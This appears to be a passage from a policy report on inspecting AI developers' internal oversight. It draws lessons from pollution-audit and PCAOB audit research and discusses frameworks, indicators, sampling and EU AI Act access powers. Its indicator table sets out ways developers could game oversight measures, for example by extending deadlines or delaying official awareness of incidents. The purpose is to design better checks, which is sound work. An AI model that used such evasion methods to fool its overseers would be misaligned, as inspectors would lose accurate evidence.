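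The regulator's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. An honest report gave a plant a reason to change only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

### Which part of the reform worked

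Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some not to work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. If auditors were re-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them business.

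There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. Pay for accuracy started only in the second year, when the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests the pay affected what they reported, although any other change at the start of the year that affected only those auditors could also explain the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently re-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, possibly because they realised somebody might check them there too.

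The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but their estimate of what plants spent on reducing pollution is incomplete. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if auditors began to collude with the people re-checking them. Plants had not relapsed when surveyed six months after the last visit, but they may have expected the new system to continue.

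### What inspection did to American audits

American companies still choose and pay their auditors, although at a listed company a committee of directors, not management, must make the appointment. Inspectors from the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, check the auditors' work afterwards. The effect of these inspections on audits of internal controls is especially relevant to AI, because in these audits an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's own checks on its accounts work, much as an external reviewer might assess an AI developer's checks on its safety tests. An adverse opinion means the auditor found a material weakness in the company's checks.

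The Big Four audit firms gave adverse opinions to 10% of clients in 2005 but only 1.9% in 2010. Companies might have improved, or auditors might have stopped finding problems. The PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions.

DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied 13,933 of these opinions for the financial years 2010 to 2013 to see whether an audit firm issued more adverse opinions after inspectors had criticised more of its control audits. They allowed for differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% when inspectors had criticised about 3% of the audits they examined, and 5.2% when they had criticised about 39%.

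The researchers tested whether auditors issued more adverse opinions just to please the inspectors. Criticism of other parts of the firms' audits had no detectable effect on opinions about controls. Companies that later had to correct their accounts, and so probably deserved an adverse opinion, became more likely to get one. Audit firms that issued more adverse opinions before an inspection did not receive milder inspection reports. The published version, by DeFond and Lennox (2017), has the same main conclusions.

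Even in 2013, only 9% of Big Four clients whose accounts proved materially wrong had received an adverse opinion, up from 3.8% in 2010. The study had no uninspected American audit firms for comparison, because the PCAOB inspects every firm that audits listed companies.

Some governments have barred PCAOB inspectors from examining auditors who work for companies listed in the United States, so researchers can compare foreign auditors who are open to inspection with those who are not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found higher-quality audits where inspectors had access. However, governments chose whether to allow inspection, so countries that refused may also have differed in other ways.

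Inspection also seems to affect work that inspectors never see. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the PCAOB. An auditor's first inspection improved its audits of these companies, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. Shroff, in *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, starts from the similar observation that such companies report more reliably after inspectors visit their auditor, although the PCAOB has no direct authority over the companies. The audit firms apparently changed how they worked in general, and a regulator would want the same from an AI developer's reviewers.

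Within American firms, too, the effect of an inspection extends beyond the inspected audit. Aobdia reports in *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* that when inspectors find a deficient audit, the firm puts more effort into that client and into other clients of the same office or partner. The client also becomes more likely to change auditors, which could mean it wants a better auditor or a less demanding one.

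Other companies pay less attention to the inspectors' criticisms. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that Lennox and Pittman examined 483 published inspection reports and found that unfavorable ones did not reduce an audit firm's market share. The reports don't name the clients, so a company whose own audit was deficient may learn that from its auditor, while other companies see only that some of the firm's work was poor.

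### How to read a deficiency rate

The PCAOB's best-known measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for an opinion. Its *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024) reports a rate of 46% for 2023, with rates at the six largest firms ranging from 18% to 86%. That is poor after about two decades of inspections. But the rate also depends on how closely inspectors look. Between 2010 and 2013, the average share of Big Four audits with deficient work on internal controls rose from about 4% to 33%, while auditors were apparently getting better at finding weaknesses.

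The opposite may have happened recently. The PCAOB's 2025 inspections, whose results were published in August 2026, found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits examined, down from 20% a year earlier and 26% the year before that. At Ernst & Young, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), estimates that a fall as large as the latest one for the four firms would occur by chance about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%.

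Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. Audit firms have 30 days to contest a draft inspection report before the PCAOB's board, and can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that some firms may have had findings removed this way, partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post acknowledges that this is speculation about a secret process. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, the Center for Audit Quality attributes the better results to the profession's commitment to continuous improvement, but the Center represents the audit firms.

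Both explanations could be partly right, and the published rates can't distinguish between them. An AI regulator would have the same problem if it reported only the number of deficient reviews. It could reduce this problem by choosing part of its sample at random every year and assessing that part with the same tests each year, whatever else its inspectors examined.

### The link to internal audit

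Inspecting a company's outside auditor could strengthen the company's internal audit. An auditor worried about the next inspection would test more of the company's controls and ask for better evidence that they work. The company would then document its controls and have its own staff test them, to find faults before the auditor does. Some of that work would go to internal audit, giving it a stronger case for more people and better access.

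CBIZ, which sells help with audits, explains in *Turning PCAOB Inspection Findings into Audit Readiness* how complicated estimates raise the standard for documentation and for managers' reviews of their own figures. CBIZ has an interest in making such work sound necessary, but the account is plausible.

The first step has the best evidence, from DeFond and Lennox. They also found that the largest audit firms charged clients more after critical inspections, which is consistent with extra testing. For the next step, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* (Shepardson and Schroeder, 2015) examined whether audits of controls, and managers' own assessments of them, improve a company's control system. It did not examine what happens when a regulator inspects the auditor. None of these studies measured whether internal auditors gained staff, independence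 or influence with the board.

Outside auditors can use work that others have done, including the client's internal auditors, and PCAOB inspectors sometimes criticise them for relying on it too much. Inspectors made this criticism in about 4% of the inspected audits in DeFond and Lennox's sample. DeFond and Lennox found no clear change in auditors' opinions afterwards, but auditors issued more adverse opinions after inspectors criticised how they tested controls over specific accounts. An auditor criticised for relying too much on others' work could insist on better internal audit work, or could stop using internal audit and repeat the tests. Repeating the tests would satisfy the inspector and might weaken internal audit's position in the company.

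Audit firms also send their own inspectors to examine some of their audits. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* describes how audit teams can often predict which audits the inspectors will pick, and concentrate their effort there. The team's effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but increases on the client's later audits after a bad one. The extra work improves the client's accounts only if the PCAOB has not judged the firm's internal inspection programme deficient.

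Of the accounting research, this is the closest to the arrangement a regulator would want at an AI developer, in which an outside inspector judges whether the company's own checks work. The PCAOB's judgement did distinguish internal checks that led to better results from those that did not, but that doesn't show that the PCAOB made the better programmes good. The relapse after a good rating also suggests a risk with predictable internal audits. If engineers at a developer know which release the auditors will examine, they may take unusual care over that one and relax afterwards.

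### More work, higher fees and fewer auditors

Auditors have long complained that inspections make them work more without learning more. In interviews that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said that critical findings reflected differences in professional judgement, not failed audits. The industry also points to how few audits lead to major corrections of the accounts. According to an article from NACD, an association of company directors, inspectors judged 1,451 of 4,668 audits (about 31%) at annually inspected American firms deficient between 2009 and 2022, but only 37 of the 4,668 led to such a correction.

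Those figures show that serious errors usually don't come to light after a deficient audit, but the criticism may still have been useful. An auditor can reach the right conclusion without enough evidence because most companies' accounts are roughly right. Some errors are also never discovered. Most new AI models will probably not cause a catastrophe either, so a careless safety review would usually look correct afterwards. A regulator that judged reviewers only by later accidents would learn very little about their work.

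Inspection may also raise audit fees. *PCAOB inspection deficiencies and audit fees* argues that clients will pay more because a bad inspection report gives them a reason to demand a better audit. DeFond and Lennox found a significant increase only among the firms the PCAOB inspects every year, possibly because smaller firms' clients would not pay for extra work. Higher fees are weak evidence of quality, since they can reflect more useful testing, more paperwork or just higher prices. Even a large increase in the cost of an outside review would be small compared with what a frontier developer spends on a model, so the delay might trouble the company more.

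Inspection could also cause a shortage of reviewers, which would be hard to solve with money. *PCAOB international inspections* reports that foreign audit firms increased their staff considerably after inspections began, but were the main auditor for fewer clients. Firms that added more staff tended to have fewer deficient audits. This may have been a good trade-off in accounting, where most companies could find another auditor. But very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and if one of them stopped because inspection was too burdensome, a developer might have no independent reviewer left.

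The most serious of these problems is probably the risk that reviewers will concentrate on whatever inspectors check. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) still lists audits of internal controls among the areas with recurring deficiencies, long after inspectors started concentrating on them. Inspection therefore does not guarantee lasting improvement even in the areas inspectors focus on. Reviewers have less reason to improve elsewhere, although the results for foreign auditors suggest that some of the benefit spreads.

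### Who appoints, pays, re-checks and publishes

The two bodies of evidence come from quite different arrangements.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | American listed companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the auditor | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The company, through a committee of directors |
| Who pays | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat rate and later according to accuracy | The company, at a negotiated price |
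| Who re-checks the work | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges | PCAOB inspectors |
| Who sees the result | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | The public sees the auditor's opinion and part of the inspection report |

A lottery for reviewers would be harder to run in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. If only three or four evaluators were qualified to review a frontier developer, some would have commercial ties to it, and changing reviewers often would give more of them access to its secrets. A regulator could exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest and draw one at random from the rest for a term covering several releases. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when an auditor needs time to learn the client's business.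 Letting the developer's board appoint the reviewer would be simpler, but it would protect the reviewer from management and not from a board that wanted good news.

It would be easier to change who pays. A levy on a handful of large developers could fund a central pool, and the regulator could set a fee that covers the work, which the old prices in Gujarat did not. Paying reviewers for accuracy is less attractive outside technical tests. The colleges could compare two readings of the same pollutant, and an inspector could repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but no comparable measurement exists for whether a safety committee is independent. On such questions, a reviewer who earned a bonus for agreeing with the inspector would try to guess the inspector's opinion.

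For inspectors to re-check a review, the developer would have to keep an exact copy of the tested model, along with the tools and settings. The typical re-check in Gujarat took place about ten days after the audit, and a developer might have altered its model by then. Models can also give different answers to the same question, so inspectors would have to repeat a test several times before accusing a reviewer of misreporting it. At a developer with four releases a year, a 20% sample of whole reviews would cover less than one release a year, so it would make more sense to sample tests within each review. If a review included 50 tests, inspectors could repeat ten that the reviewer could not predict.

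The same method would work for internal audit. Inspectors could re-examine the evidence for one in five of the problems that internal auditors had recorded as solved. This would test internal audit directly, without waiting for pressure on the external reviewer to affect it. Auditors could also tell any manager who pressed them to close a finding too soon that inspectors might check the evidence.

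A developer's directors would benefit more from knowing what inspectors found in the review of their own company than from reading the inspectors' published opinion of each reviewer. PCAOB rules allow an audit firm to tell a client's audit committee about nonpublic findings, but directors have to know to ask. An AI regulator could send the findings directly to the board. It could also publish the number of draft findings it dropped after reviewers objected. This would reveal no technical secrets and would help outsiders judge a sudden improvement like the one in the latest Big Four results.

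## What an inspector could measure at an AI developer

Several standards cover parts of an AI developer's internal oversight, though none covers all of it. Some are specific enough that an inspector could check compliance using minutes, logs and interviews. Turning the standards into numbers is harder, because a company that knows how the regulator calculates a number can often improve it without improving its oversight.

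### Commitment 8 of the European code

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice divides the management of severe risks into four responsibilities, and it is the most specific of these standards about who does what. The code binds only the developers that sign it, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that Europe has no harmonised standard for general-purpose models yet. Inspectors elsewhere could still borrow the code's definitions.

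The European Commission lets developers choose how to organise these responsibilities, but the code describes one arrangement in enough detail for an inspector to check. A developer that adopts this arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under that arrangement | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the board, or a suitable independent body | The committee's mandate, papers and minutes |
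| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development, with operational managers below them | Whether each risk has a named owner who can change or stop the work |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products | Job descriptions, reporting lines and who decides the executive's pay |
| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit team or its equivalent, and outside assurance as appropriate | The audit plan, the reports to the board and the evidence behind them |

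An inspector could verify the separation in the third row in an afternoon by comparing two or three job descriptions, but would need much longer to learn whether the risk executive ever wins a dispute with the head of research.

The code also requires the company to give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. An inspector could usefully check computing power. If the monitoring team asked for processors to repeat a safety test and the company gave them to a product team instead, the monitors had to rely on the result the builders reported. The code suggests judging risk culture by signs such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that staff actually use.

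The code's wording leaves room for evasion. It mentions internal auditors "if available", and many of its duties apply only "as appropriate". A developer could claim that a small committee reading management's summaries is equivalent to an internal audit team, and an inspector could spend most of a visit disputing that claim.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) should reduce such disputes. It examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what developers should do first, focusing on the four responsibilities because they most need clarification. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text, related law and the purpose of each rule, and compares the requirements with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also recommends priorities and provides a detailed checklist for all four responsibilities.

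A common checklist would help inspectors compare developers, and a company's internal auditors could work through it before an inspection. But a company can satisfy many questions about responsibilities by creating a post or renaming a committee. An inspector could guard against this by asking for a recent decision to support each answer. For example, if a company says its risk executive can challenge a release, the inspector could ask for records of the last challenge and what happened next.

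### Management standards, assurance levels and audit design

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how organisations manage AI. It applies to a hospital that buys an AI tool as much as to the company that trained the model. An organisation that follows it must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people, run internal audits at planned intervals, have senior managers review the results, and correct failures. Independent bodies certify organisations that comply.

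To check that this cycle works, an inspector could use the standard to follow one risk from first assessment through audit to correction. The standard doesn't set a level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The company decides which activities the certificate covers, so a certificate for a customer chatbot would provide little evidence about the experimental models that researchers use internally.

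Developers already publish similar certificates. Gomez and colleagues cite ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports (accountants' examinations of a service company's controls) as evidence about security at OpenAI and Anthropic. They found little sign that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the company. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly describe one system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

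Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced developers to reach level 2 soon, which would give reviewers more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. An inspector could use the scale to decide how far to rely on an external review. A favourable level 1 report on one model is weak evidence that the developer's board works well, even if the tests were thorough.

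Gomez and colleagues set out the choices a developer has to make about internal audit, and an inspector could check each one. The head of internal audit should propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board should approve it. The plan can cover models, technical systems and governance. Model audits cost the most and delay releases the most. Governance audits are comparatively cheap and cause little friction.

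A cautious head of audit could therefore fill a plan with governance reviews and avoid any audit that the engineers would dislike. An inspector who read the plan would see this pattern. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture of audits at all three levels most resilient, because a check at one level can detect a failure at another. They also compare in-house auditors, who pose less of a security risk, with outside firms, whose independence is easier to defend, and see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. These proposals are based on reasoning, and nobody has yet tested them at a frontier developer.

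### What twelve safety frameworks commit developers to

A developer would find it awkward to reject its own safety framework as a standard, but many frameworks contain little that an inspector could enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

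The researchers used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "may consider" earned less credit than firm commitments. The criteria covered how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs the whole process, with equal weight for each of these four areas.

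Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%. A framework that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most of what the weaker frameworks lack on governance is already in a competitor's framework. A framework assembled the same way for risk analysis would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody has worked out how to do it well.

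| Criterion | Highest score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic 25%; the other nine 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42 25%; Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; the other seven 0% |
| External audit and review | G42, 90% | Anthropic 75%; OpenAI 50%; Cohere 25%; Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI 10% |

The seven companies that scored zero on internal audit were OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Even Microsoft's framework leaves it unclear whether internal auditors examine AI risks or only check that staff follow procedures. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

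Frameworks were much better at describing how a company decides whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this, and an inspector could compare a real release with the procedure in the framework. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, so at many companies the inspector might find a clear procedure but nobody with a duty to challenge how managers applied it.

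These scores grade documents, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, a document describing the model and its tests, despite having promised to share its results. Amazon and Meta scored zero on internal audit, although Schuett noted that the large technology companies do seem to have internal auditors. A zero means only that the company's framework gives those auditors no role.

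A developer can also make good commitments and still have a bad process. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well for setting a danger threshold but set it too high, or promise an external audit but choose an incompetent auditor. The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati technology company that came third overall. They disclose this, but a regulator would want someone else to score G42.

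Other rankings give different results because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence such as safety research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy from May 2025, and the company released a new version in February 2026. An inspector could still use the criteria, but would have to score the new policy and check whether the company follows it.

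### Five indicators and how to game them

American nuclear operators report performance indicators every quarter, and an AI regulator could ask developers for similar indicators. It could base at least five on the standards above, though each can mislead an inspector who sees only its total.

| Indicator | Definition | Evidence | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue corrective actions | Share of open actions past their original deadline | Internal audit's list, with the history of every date | Extend deadlines, or close actions before the correction works |
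| Releases with a complete risk assessment | Share of releases and significant updates for which staff finished every step, on the released version, beforehand | Deployment logs, test records and signed decisions | Call a significant update minor, or copy an old assessment |
| Audit access refused | Share of auditors' requests that the company refused or left unanswered after ten working days | A log that the auditors keep, and interviews with them | Discourage auditors from asking, or supply a summary in place of the records |
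| Board challenges recorded | Number of times directors asked for more evidence, changed a proposal or rejected it, and what followed | Board papers, minutes and interviews with directors | Script easy questions for the minutes |
| Time to detect and report incidents | Days from the start of an incident to awareness, and from awareness to notification | Alerts, internal messages and the report itself | Delay the moment at which anyone officially becomes aware |

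Small changes in how a measure is defined can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has 20 open corrective actions and eight have passed their original deadlines, but managers have extended six of those eight. Then 40% are overdue by the original deadlines and 10% by the revised ones. Some extensions are sensible, so the regulator could publish both figures. It could also count how many closed actions inspectors later had to reopen, which would discourage the developer from closing them too soon.

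The second indicator depends on what counts as a release. Under the code, a developer must complete a full assessment, at a minimum, before it puts a model on the market. Staff identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, staff add safeguards and repeat the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also requires a full assessment before a significant update.

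A developer that fully assessed all four of its major releases but only two of its six significant updates would report 100% if it counted only the major releases. The true figure would be 60%. Inspectors should therefore take the list of releases and updates from the deployment logs, not from the team that writes the assessments. The code allows staff to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so inspectors would also need to see why staff thought nothing relevant had changed.

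Refused access is harder to interpret, because a company could hand over every organisation chart, refuse every log and still report that it grants most requests. The regulator should therefore count requests and refusals separately for each of the four kinds of information that Gomez and colleagues say auditors need: structural (such as organisation charts), procedural (internal reports), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and test results).

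Some refusals have good security reasons. Gomez and colleagues describe ways to provide access securely, including a closed room where auditors can read files they can't copy, and access that expires after a set time. A fair definition would count a request as refused only if the company offered no workable alternative. A refusal rate of zero might mean that the auditors had given up asking, so inspectors should ask them in private what else they wanted to see.

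The number of challenges recorded in board minutes may be the easiest indicator to fake. A company secretary can add questions to the minutes, and directors who know that someone is counting will ask more questions. Counting only challenges that led to a change, such as a new test, a condition on the release or a delay, would help. But a board may have few of these because it has good reason to trust a competent team, and a reckless company's board may have many. An inspector would learn more by reading the full records of three difficult decisions than by counting every question asked in a year.

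### The 84 days in the Medicare portal case

The time taken to report an incident looks like the simplest indicator, because calculating it requires only two dates. In OpenAI's incident involving a Medicare portal, 84 days passed between 18 June 2026 and notification on 10 September.

The total combines the time before the company knew of the problem and the time it then took to tell anyone. A company that learned of a problem on the first day and waited 84 days to report it has a problem with disclosure. If it learned on day 80 and reported four days later, it reports quickly but its monitoring is poor. An inspector who has only the start and report dates can't distinguish these cases, which need almost entirely different corrections.

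The code of practice measures only the second interval, because its deadlines for the first report run from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Under a five-day limit, a report made on day 84 would be on time if the developer learned of its model's involvement on day 80, but 79 days late if it had known from the start.

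A developer could therefore gain time by deciding that it is not aware of an incident until a committee has confirmed it. The code partly prevents this by including cases where the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause. But it requires incident reports to give the dates when the incident started and ended, not the date when the developer found out. Inspectors would have to establish that date themselves, from the first automatic alert and the first message in which an employee connected the alert to the model. The code requires developers to keep incident records for at least five years, which should give inspectors enough time.

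An average would mean little with only a few serious incidents a year, so the regulator would do better to list both intervals for every incident. It should also avoid rewarding a developer for having few incidents, since a company that looks harder for them will usually find more.

### How many records to check

Inspectors can estimate how often staff break a rule by checking a random sample of the thousands of smaller decisions that a developer records, such as changes to a filter.

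Suppose 5% of a large set of records breach the rule. The chance that *n* randomly chosen records are all compliant is then 0.95^*n*, which is about 0.049 for 59 records. Inspectors who read 59 randomly chosen records therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach, and on average they would find about three. If they find none, they can be fairly confident that the true breach rate is below about 5%.

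This assumes that inspectors recognise every breach they read. If they miss half, the number of records they need roughly doubles.

| Share of records in breach | Records needed if inspectors recognise every breach | Records needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The number of records inspectors need to check depends little on how many the company has, unless the company has few. If there are only 100 records and five are in breach, inspectors need to check 45 for the same 95% chance of finding at least one breach.

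A random sample is good at detecting common failures but bad at detecting rare ones. If only one of 10,000 records is a dangerous approval, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including it. Inspectors would also need to select records that look suspicious, and keep them separate from the random sample when calculating failure rates. They would need to draw the random sample from the records of the system that carries out the changes. If staff gave an internal model new permissions without asking anybody, the change would not appear in the company's list of approvals, so no sample from that list could reveal it.

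### Whether two inspectors would agree

A rate estimated from a sample of records is reliable only if different inspectors would judge the same record the same way. Inspectors should agree on whether a report arrived within five days, but they may disagree on whether the evidence justified closing a finding, which is partly a matter of opinion. The regulator can measure how often they disagree by having two inspectors judge the same records independently.

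Suppose two inspectors review the same 200 findings that a developer's internal auditors have closed. The first inspector accepts 150 of the closures and the second accepts 140. Both accept 125 and both reject 35, so they agree on 160, or 80%. However, two people who accept most closures will often agree by chance. If their judgements were unrelated, we would expect both to accept 52.5% of the closures (0.75 × 0.70) and both to reject 7.5% (0.25 × 0.30), giving 60% agreement.

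Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible beyond chance, which here is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At 0.5, the inspectors agree to some extent on what makes a good closure, but they disagree about 40 of the 75 closures that at least one of them rejected. A developer could fairly complain that the result depended on which inspector reviewed its closures.

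Kappa can also look poor when nearly every record is acceptable. If each inspector accepts 95% of records and they agree on 92%, they would have agreed on 90.5% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.16. The regulator should therefore publish the full counts alongside kappa. A high kappa doesn't show that the inspectors are right, since two people with the same training can make the same mistake.

In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, one researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team discussed and revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably improved the scores, but it doesn't show how closely two people working separately would have agreed. An inspectorate would need to know that before it penalised a company because its score fell from 50% to 25%. Inspectors could practise on the same set of old cases until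 they agreed more often, and the regulator could rewrite any criterion they still disagreed on.

### Whether good process predicts safety

These measures matter mainly if developers with better processes are also safer. Stelling and colleagues assume that better frameworks mean lower risk when they suggest that developers could improve safety substantially by copying their competitors' best commitments. Nobody has tested that assumption for frontier AI.

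The hospital studies suggest that a process measure is a better guide to outcomes when the process is closer to the harm. The Norwegian inspectors checked how soon sepsis patients got antibiotics, which doctors have strong medical reasons to care about, while the South African hospitals mostly got better at meeting general accreditation standards. By analogy, an AI regulator should have most confidence in indicators closely connected to the risk. If a developer never tested the version it released, its test results can't support the claim that the version is safe. A busy board committee is weaker evidence about safety, because many more steps lie between the committee's work and a safe model, and any of them can fail.

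It would be difficult to test statistically whether developers with better process scores are safer. Researchers would need a proxy for catastrophes, such as how often an independent team gets past a model's safeguards. The correlation between process scores and this proxy would have to be at least about 0.58 with twelve developers, or 0.88 with five, to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A weaker but real correlation would probably go undetected, and a strong one could still arise because rich companies can afford both good auditors and good safeguards.

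Researchers would have more data if they compared releases within each company. They could check, for example, whether models that went through a rushed assessment later needed more emergency fixes. If they did, a regulator would have better grounds for choosing one indicator over another, though this would not prove that the process prevents disasters.

### How indicators go out of date

Even an indicator that predicts safety today may not do so for long. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to list its assumptions, such as which tools customers can connect to the model, and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold.

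An indicator can go out of date less visibly, because the company keeps reporting a number. Stelling and colleagues examined twelve frameworks. Most covered two to four kinds of risk, and all scored 10% or less on having a process to identify new kinds. A developer could therefore complete its assessment for every release and still miss a danger that was not on its list. Companies also use powerful models internally before release, and Gomez and colleagues say that outside assurance largely misses the risks of doing so. If more of the risk comes from internal use over time, an indicator that counts only public releases will cover less of it each year.

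The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. At the rate that Gomez and colleagues cite, a developer would release six or seven models between reviews. Measures of overdue actions or refused access could probably stay unchanged for that long, because they don't depend on what the models can do. The regulator couldn't keep the same definition of a complete risk assessment for that long, and might need to revise it after any major change in how companies build or use their models.

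Frequent revision of the indicators would make improvements as hard to interpret as the Federal Reserve's revised bank ratings. The regulator could reduce this problem by calculating both the old and new versions of an indicator for a year. If a developer scored 95% on the old version and 70% on the new one in the same year, the difference would come from the change in definition. Revision also gives companies a chance to lobby for an easier test. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their own frameworks without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. The code now requires signatories to record how and why they change their frameworks, and a regulator could publish a similar record for its indicators.

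## What the law lets regulators see at AI developers

Most of the evidence an inspector would want, such as deployment logs, audit plans and board minutes, is in the developer's own files. A regulator can demand this evidence only if a law allows it. The European Commission can now demand documents from frontier developers and run its own tests on their models. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York mainly require developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

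None of these laws sets up routine or random on-site inspections of how a developer manages catastrophic risks. The EU comes closest, because its officials can enter a developer's European offices, even without warning, but only to check compliance with the rules for products such as chatbots, not the rules for the models behind them.

### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can start with written questions and, in the most serious cases, take a model off the market.

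Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents the act requires it to keep, and for any other information needed to judge whether the developer complies. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, and the developer must supply the information. The Commission doesn't need to suspect an offence, so it could put the same questions to every developer each year, or to a few picked at random. But the developer always has time to prepare, and officials see only what the developer sends them.

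It is less clear how far such a request can reach into internal oversight. Article 55 of the act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It doesn't mention boards or internal auditors. To get the minutes of a meeting where directors discussed a release, the Commission would have to argue that it needed them to judge whether the company had assessed the risk properly. That argument seems reasonable, but a developer could contest it.

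Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself. It can do so when the documents don't show whether the developer complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent scientists who advise it. The article seems to have been written for specific concerns rather than regular checks. Still, the office could probably justify evaluating each leading model in turn as an investigation of systemic risk.

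*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It lets officials ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. They can ask for as much access as the developer gives its own employees. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. It may also have to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn their tests and prepare its next model for them.

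These powers are a large change for the Commission, which as recently as May 2026 depended on what companies offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered access to one of its models, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to access.

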